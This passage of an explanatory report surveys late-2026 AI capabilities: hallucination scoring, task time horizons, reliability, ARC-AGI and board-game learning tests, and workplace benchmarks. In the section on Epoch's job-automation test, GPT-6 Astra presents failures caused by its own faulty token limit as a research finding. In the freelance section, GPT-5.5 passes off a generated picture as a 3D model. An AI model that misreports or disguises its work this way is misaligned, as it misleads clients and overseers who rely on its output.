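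Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Here is what happens to a model that is 70% sure of an answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
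|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Changing the penalty changes which model is best. On the figures above, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon until the penalty reaches nearly 3 points. At a penalty of 9, Fable's total falls below zero and Argon comes first. Fable would therefore be the better choice when wrong answers do little harm, and Argon when they could do serious harm.

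The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight in its October index to avoiding hallucination. But it gives 10% to accuracy on the same questions, so a company still gains more from a model that knows more than from one that hallucinates less.

### How long a task can a model do reliably?

Someone who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs a success rate far above 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR's curve can be rearranged to give the horizon at any success rate p:

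horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon. The eightfold gap between the two published figures means that 1/β is 1.5. The last three rows of this table extend the curve to success rates that METR does not report.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. If one short task in a hundred had a faulty checker, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

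Comparing individual models shows how unreliable the extrapolation is. Metavert lists 50% and 80% time horizons from METR's data file, and the last column here extends each model's curve.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 3 minutes |

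Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half that of Opus 4.6, but its estimated 80% horizon is longer. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so Gemini may not be more dependable. Even so, ranking models by 50% horizon is a poor way to choose one to work unsupervised.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the ones it measures, but it has too little data to test this. The current estimate from its data is that the measured horizons double every 129 days. If that pace held for the 99% horizon, it would grow from 44 seconds to an hour in a little over two years.

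### Does the same task give the same result?

A 50% success rate could mean that a model always succeeds at half the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time on every task. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 was in between. It always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. If its chance on each inconsistent task was 50%, it would have about a 34% chance of completing a randomly chosen task five times in a row. If its chance was 50% on every task, that figure would be about 3%. A few trial runs of a recurring job therefore give a fairly good indication of whether the model can do it reliably.

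Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of consistency for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each task used from two benchmarks, turning off the random choice of tokens where possible. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking up information and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

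The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded.

| Successful runs out of 5 | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly due to the formula, under which a model that always fails a task scores 1, the maximum. If that model improves to solving the task half the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score drops to 0.

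The study's broader reliability score also covers robustness, meaning whether a model copes with faults and changes in wording, and predictability, meaning whether its stated confidence matches its results. The overall score improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, even though accuracy rose much more. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many had more trouble when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

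Models' stated confidence now matches their average success rate more closely, but this doesn't always help a user decide what to check. For example, a model that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse.

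The study is good evidence that reliability had not improved as much as accuracy by mid-2026. However, it used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all agents. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the leading models of late 2026, so it does not show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that errors in language models compound. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a 5% chance of error at each step, it completes just 20 steps without an error 36% of the time.

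The usual reply is that this calculation treats every error as permanent, whereas models often notice mistakes and repair them. If a model makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, its chance of finishing n steps successfully is

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps with 1% errors |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
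| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Reasoning models' accuracy depends partly on correcting their own mistakes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer and is right 80% of the time can make at most about one error that ruins an answer per 45,000 tokens. Its written working typically contains many more mistakes than that, along with attempts to correct them.

METR's data allow a rough test on longer tasks. If a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours made fatal errors at a constant rate, its chance of success would halve with every additional 12 hours of task length.

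| Time the task takes a person | Success if fatal errors occur at a constant rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 28% |

Models do worse on short tasks than they would if errors compounded at a steady rate, and on long tasks METR's curve of their success rate falls more slowly than that assumption predicts. Length is therefore not the only reason they fail. Some short tasks are beyond a model, and some long ones suit it well. The comparison is weak for long tasks, because METR chose the shape of the curve and had few tasks of more than 16 hours. The curve also doesn't prove that models correct their own errors, since a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

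LeCun's arithmetic applies best where a model can't detect its errors or can't undo them. An agent can see that a program has failed a test and try to fix it, but a false date in a report may go unnoticed. In the τ-bench runs, models most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the latest models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones.

### How jagged are the models now?

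Jaggedness means that a model is expert at one task but poor at another that people find no harder. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, helped coin the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. In his essay *The Shape of AI*, he was still puzzled that models could do very hard mathematics but were bad at simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine.

By November 2026, Mollick thought the unevenness in models' abilities had changed. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published criticism. Mollick checked it himself and with other models, and found no major errors.

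The problems Mollick found were in taste and judgement. The first version was accurate but dull, a fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not found any of them without help. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was the model's weakness and how much was his own failure to explain what he wanted.

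His account is one experienced user's impression, based on tasks he chose. It also seems to conflict with Fable's hallucination rate of 57%, probably because the benchmark tests recall on difficult questions, while Fable could consult sources for the website and used other agents to check its claims. Simple factual errors have become rarer in work of this kind but still occur in answers that rely on memory.

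Benchmarks show a similar divide between reasoning and recall. On HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge questions. No model led all nine tests in the firm's October index, and six models led at least one.

An upgrade can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the overall index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. A company that has built a process around one version can't assume that the next will do that job as well.

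### Which well-known failures remain?

Older models often overlooked details in the middle of a long text. This problem seems largely fixed, at least for finding specific items. Willison reports that in OpenAI's test with eight planted items, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts up to twice as long.

Using everything relevant in a long document remains much harder. The benchmark GDP.pdf contains 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, and the evidence for an answer may be spread across text, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion that applies. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and the best score in the October index was still 33%.

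The strict grading makes these models look worse than they are. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all of them, and so pass, on about a third of the tasks, if its errors were independent. That accuracy may be good enough for a first draft, but for an insurance claim, one missed exclusion could make the whole answer wrong.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many other weaknesses, mostly in models from before 2026. GPT-4 struggled with puzzles about what another person believes, which young children can solve. Later models such as o1-mini could solve many of the standard versions, but small changes to a puzzle still led them to make mistakes. The survey also describes models that reached different conclusions when researchers changed the order of the information or added irrelevant details.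 Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity to wording persisted into mid-2026, though the latest models in their study were generally somewhat better.

Vision has improved, but it probably remains a weak point. In January, METR gave poor perception as one reason models had very short time horizons when they used a computer by looking at the screen. The current models are newer than the ones METR tested, and OpenAI now sells GPT-6 Astra for this kind of computer use. But in November, Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that tests whether agents can read architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans well enough to produce professional work from them, which suggests they do not consider the problem solved.

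## Can they handle unfamiliar problems and learn from experience?

In May 2025, leading models failed almost completely at the best-known test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. Eighteen months later, leading models had nearly perfect scores on that test and its harder successor. Their ability to learn from practice has improved more slowly. Epoch AI tests this ability with a board game, and models first improved substantially over repeated play in autumn 2026.

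### Working out a rule from examples

The researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns new rules rather than how much it already knows. In the first two versions, each task has a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one simple task from the first version, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background. The "after" grids are the same except that yellow fills every area the green lines enclose. Other tasks have different rules, so memorising this one is little help.

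The tasks are meant to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, was solved by at least two members of the public without any training. Between 2 and 10 people tried each task, so on some tasks, most of the people who tried may have failed.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper that introduced the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored within two points of that. The test tasks are hidden so that models can't memorise the answers, but companies can still train models on thousands of similar puzzles. The scores are good evidence that models can find new rules of this type, but weaker evidence that they can solve other unfamiliar problems.

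### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The test also measures how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline.

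People could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize now runs models in two setups, which give very different results.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

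The standard scores for the November models come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two releases. ARC Prize lists Fable's score of 97.7% without naming the setup, but that is too high to be the standard result.

A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two setups differ in what the model retains between them. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that with both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

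ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six reasoning settings. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at all of them, even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. This suggests that it failed there mainly because it lost its earlier thinking, and much less because it couldn't work out the games.

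The adapted setup is probably the fairer test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. ARC Prize reports results from both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, and believes such a system should succeed in the standard setup.

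In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. In a separate experiment where the model could run code, it started the game tu93 by writing a program to navigate the maze. It then added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another that checked its predictions against what happened.

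ARC Prize concludes that this is meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real problems. The ability is also far from universal among recent models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% respectively. Some of that gap may come from the setup.

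### Puzzles of growing length

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how reasoning models handle longer versions of familiar puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

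The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the study counted these as failures. He also argued that the largest towers required more output than the models could produce. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they did well.

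The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is clearly right. The objection about output limits explains less, because the models also failed on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Solving that takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the models could use 64,000.

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and a version of Qwen Plus. Accuracy again fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

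Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with real reasoning ability should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi is LeCun's compounding of errors again, and it predicts a collapse for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of success is

p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | 99.9% | 99.99% |
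|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Less than 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows for only about three more disks. A careful person who couldn't check for mistakes would show the same pattern.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model's training data probably contained many more solutions to it than to the river crossing. This supports a narrower criticism, that the success of early 2025 models depended heavily on how familiar a puzzle was.

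Neither study includes a current frontier model, so the sizes at which the tested models failed are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The best models can now play long, unfamiliar games, and a model with a programming tool can solve a tower of any practical size by writing a few lines of code. Without tools, accuracy probably still drops sharply at some length, because all models make some errors.

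### Notes or new parameters?

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after training. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns each game by keeping a record of it in its input, while its parameters stay the same. An agent that saves notes to a file learns in much the same way over a longer period. Its user can read, correct or delete the notes. However, the model has to reread them each time, and they help only if it wrote down the right lessons.

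The alternative is to keep training the model, so that experience changes its parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a small model read a passage, wrote training material about it and trained on that material. Reinforcement learning was used to reward the model for writing material that worked well. The model could then answer 47% of questions about a passage without having the text in front of it, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

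Companies have other reasons not to let their products change in this way. Millions of customers share the same parameters, so a model that learned from one customer's private files might reveal them to another. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests as the model changed.

Simply keeping earlier experience in the model's context worked better than dedicated memory products in a 2026 benchmark by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, summarised in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*. The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. It measures how much a system gains from experience, so a model doesn't get credit for being good at the start. The tests used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now several generations old.

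### Practising a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at Earthborne Rangers, a difficult board game about exploring a wilderness, by playing it repeatedly. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models haven't memorised it, and that it consists mostly of cards, so models' poor vision matters little. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

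A model plays the game ten times. It can use the first eight games to experiment and take notes, and its score is the better of the last two. The maximum score is 21 objectives, which the model has to discover for itself.

In the first results, from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. They beat older models only because they started at a higher level.

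Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round, so they could play fewer than eight. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. Even a guide containing an experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

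In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It had found a card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy. The discovery was legitimate, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned the card to test learning more broadly. Even without it, frontier models now do better on average than the median person in Epoch's study and occasionally match the best.

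A model can score high without learning from practice, so Epoch also gives models only two games, both of which count, and subtracts that score from the score after ten games. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three.

In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. All three came out in November, just over four months after Epoch stated in the title of a report that practice made no difference.

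The comparison with people is rough. Epoch recruited 15 players from its staff's personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. It measured their learning by comparing their last two games with their first two, because a person can't start again as a beginner. The players knew the early games did not count, which may have exaggerated their improvement.

In July, outside auditors made the opposite criticism, that the test's note-taking arrangements held models back. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch chose not to make models tidy their notes, because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure. The scores therefore reflect how well models learn with little help, and might be higher with a better-designed memory.

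The rapid gains on the video game Slay the Spire, where GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty, came from newer models, not from one model improving with practice. The game is also nearly a decade old, so the models' training data included a lot of writing about it.

To see how much that knowledge helped, Epoch tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original game. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and Astra is still far behind top human players, who win about 95% of runs there. But its success in a game with much less written about it suggests that its skill does not come only from advice it has read.

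### How much language does a child need?

Models need far more text than people do to learn a language. Organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 11 trillion words, at least 110,000 times as many.

Part of the difference is that the model learned much more than a language, including law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages, which no child knows. In the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words did better on some language tests than models trained on trillions. Learning grammar therefore seems to take much less text than learning everything people expect a chatbot to know.

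People often reply that pretraining should be compared with evolution as well as childhood. A network starts with random parameters, while a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, the child's 100 million words are more like the last stage of training than all of it.

The reply has some merit, but evolution cannot have passed on nearly as much information as a pretrained model contains. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, and only part of it has anything to do with the brain. Llama's parameters take up about 810 gigabytes in their usual format. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and a useful initial layout, so it resembles the researchers' work on network design and training methods at least as much as it resembles pretraining.

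Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, and from people who respond to them, none of which is included in a word count. Vision can't be the whole explanation, though, because blind children learn to speak at roughly the same age as others.

If pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, it is fairer to test how much experience a trained model needs to learn something new. The recent results on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench suggest that the best models now need about as much experience as people do, at least in games with clear rules. Pretraining itself remains very inefficient, which matters most for subjects with little text to learn from, such as a language with few written works or a company's unwritten methods.

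## How much real work can they do, and how widely are they used?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether leading models could do its employees' jobs, and none could reliably meet the standard it expects of staff. Newer models failed the same test in November. Even so, more than a billion people and a quarter of American businesses use AI. Most companies report no effect on their profits, and people disagree about whether the main cause is the models or the organisations that use them.

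### Epoch's attempt to automate its own jobs

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

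Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to automating the work.

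In one task, the models had to run a small pilot experiment for a study of AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was easier to spot. It had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a chart too cluttered to read comfortably, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

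The best models did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but less well at work that needed judgement. In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees.

In February, AI failed every task when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. There has been some progress since then, and Fable 5.1 can now make a basic chart acceptably on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work and dropped it from the test, which makes the remaining tasks harder on average. The test's eleven tasks all come from one research organisation, so they don't represent office work in general, but few other tests give models so much of the context of a real job.

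### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects from the freelance market in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project takes a person about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and they count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

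The best agent automated six of the projects (2.5%) when the test came out in late 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Part of the rise probably comes from a better setup. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

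One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those made by earlier AI models, but its prongs were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a malformed shape with no textures.

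The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, calibrated on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3%. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the fake bathroom, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. But the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track relative progress.

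Models score far higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, than on RLI. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, all from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In a typical task, the model receives the necessary files and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals then compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5, which completed 6.3% of the RLI projects, matched or beat the expert in about 85% of comparisons.

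### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from where each test sets its pass mark. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of tax work, agents are given 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. If Epoch gave credit only for work it could use without changes, the top models on its test would score zero instead of 65%.

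| Test | What counts towards the score | Best result given here |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts judge the result at least as good as a professional's | About 85% |
| Epoch's own jobs | Each requirement met, even if the work as a whole fails | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Judges find the whole project at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | The work meets at least 95% of the requirements | 10.8% |

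The pass mark can't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, because both compare the AI's work with a professional's. Length doesn't seem to explain it either. Models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizon, which works well for software, fits these results poorly. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some coding or digital art projects that would take a person hours in minutes.

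A more likely explanation is that the two tests involve different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks produce office documents, which suit language models, whereas many RLI projects require an agent to look at images or video and operate specialised software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so RLI scores may have risen since July.

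Test designers also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track frontier models, but readers can learn little from its scores about the average job.

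None of these tests covers a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and the RLI are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could replace a profession. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives attending meetings and building trust with clients over time as examples of work that such tests leave out. GDPval is probably the better guide for someone who wants a draft to edit, and the RLI for someone who wants a finished product.

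### Do programmers get more done?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February:

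| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

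Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but it can't tell by how much. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

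Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but introduces others. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They know that programmers in the first trial overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, and knowing this may have made them more realistic or just more cautious.

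Two other 2026 studies measured output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to reverse did not rise. This is good evidence against a surge in broken code. But developers told to double their output can also split one change into two or make changes that nobody needs, and the firm would have no reason to reverse those.

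Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a rough idea of how much the extra code was worth:

releases ∝ code^a × other work^(1 − a).

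If other work stayed the same, 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases imply that releases grow with the amount of code raised to the power of about 0.25. Doubling the code again would then add only about 19% more releases. The 2.8 is an upper figure, so this calculation may understate the value of code. It still illustrates why a programmer can truthfully report enormous gains while customers notice little, since someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the result.

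### Who uses AI, and how much?

Language models have spread quickly among individuals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has also more than doubled.

Use at work is shallower. The figures in this table come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

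| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Census Bureau |
| US computing and publishing firms that use AI | More than 60% | Census Bureau |
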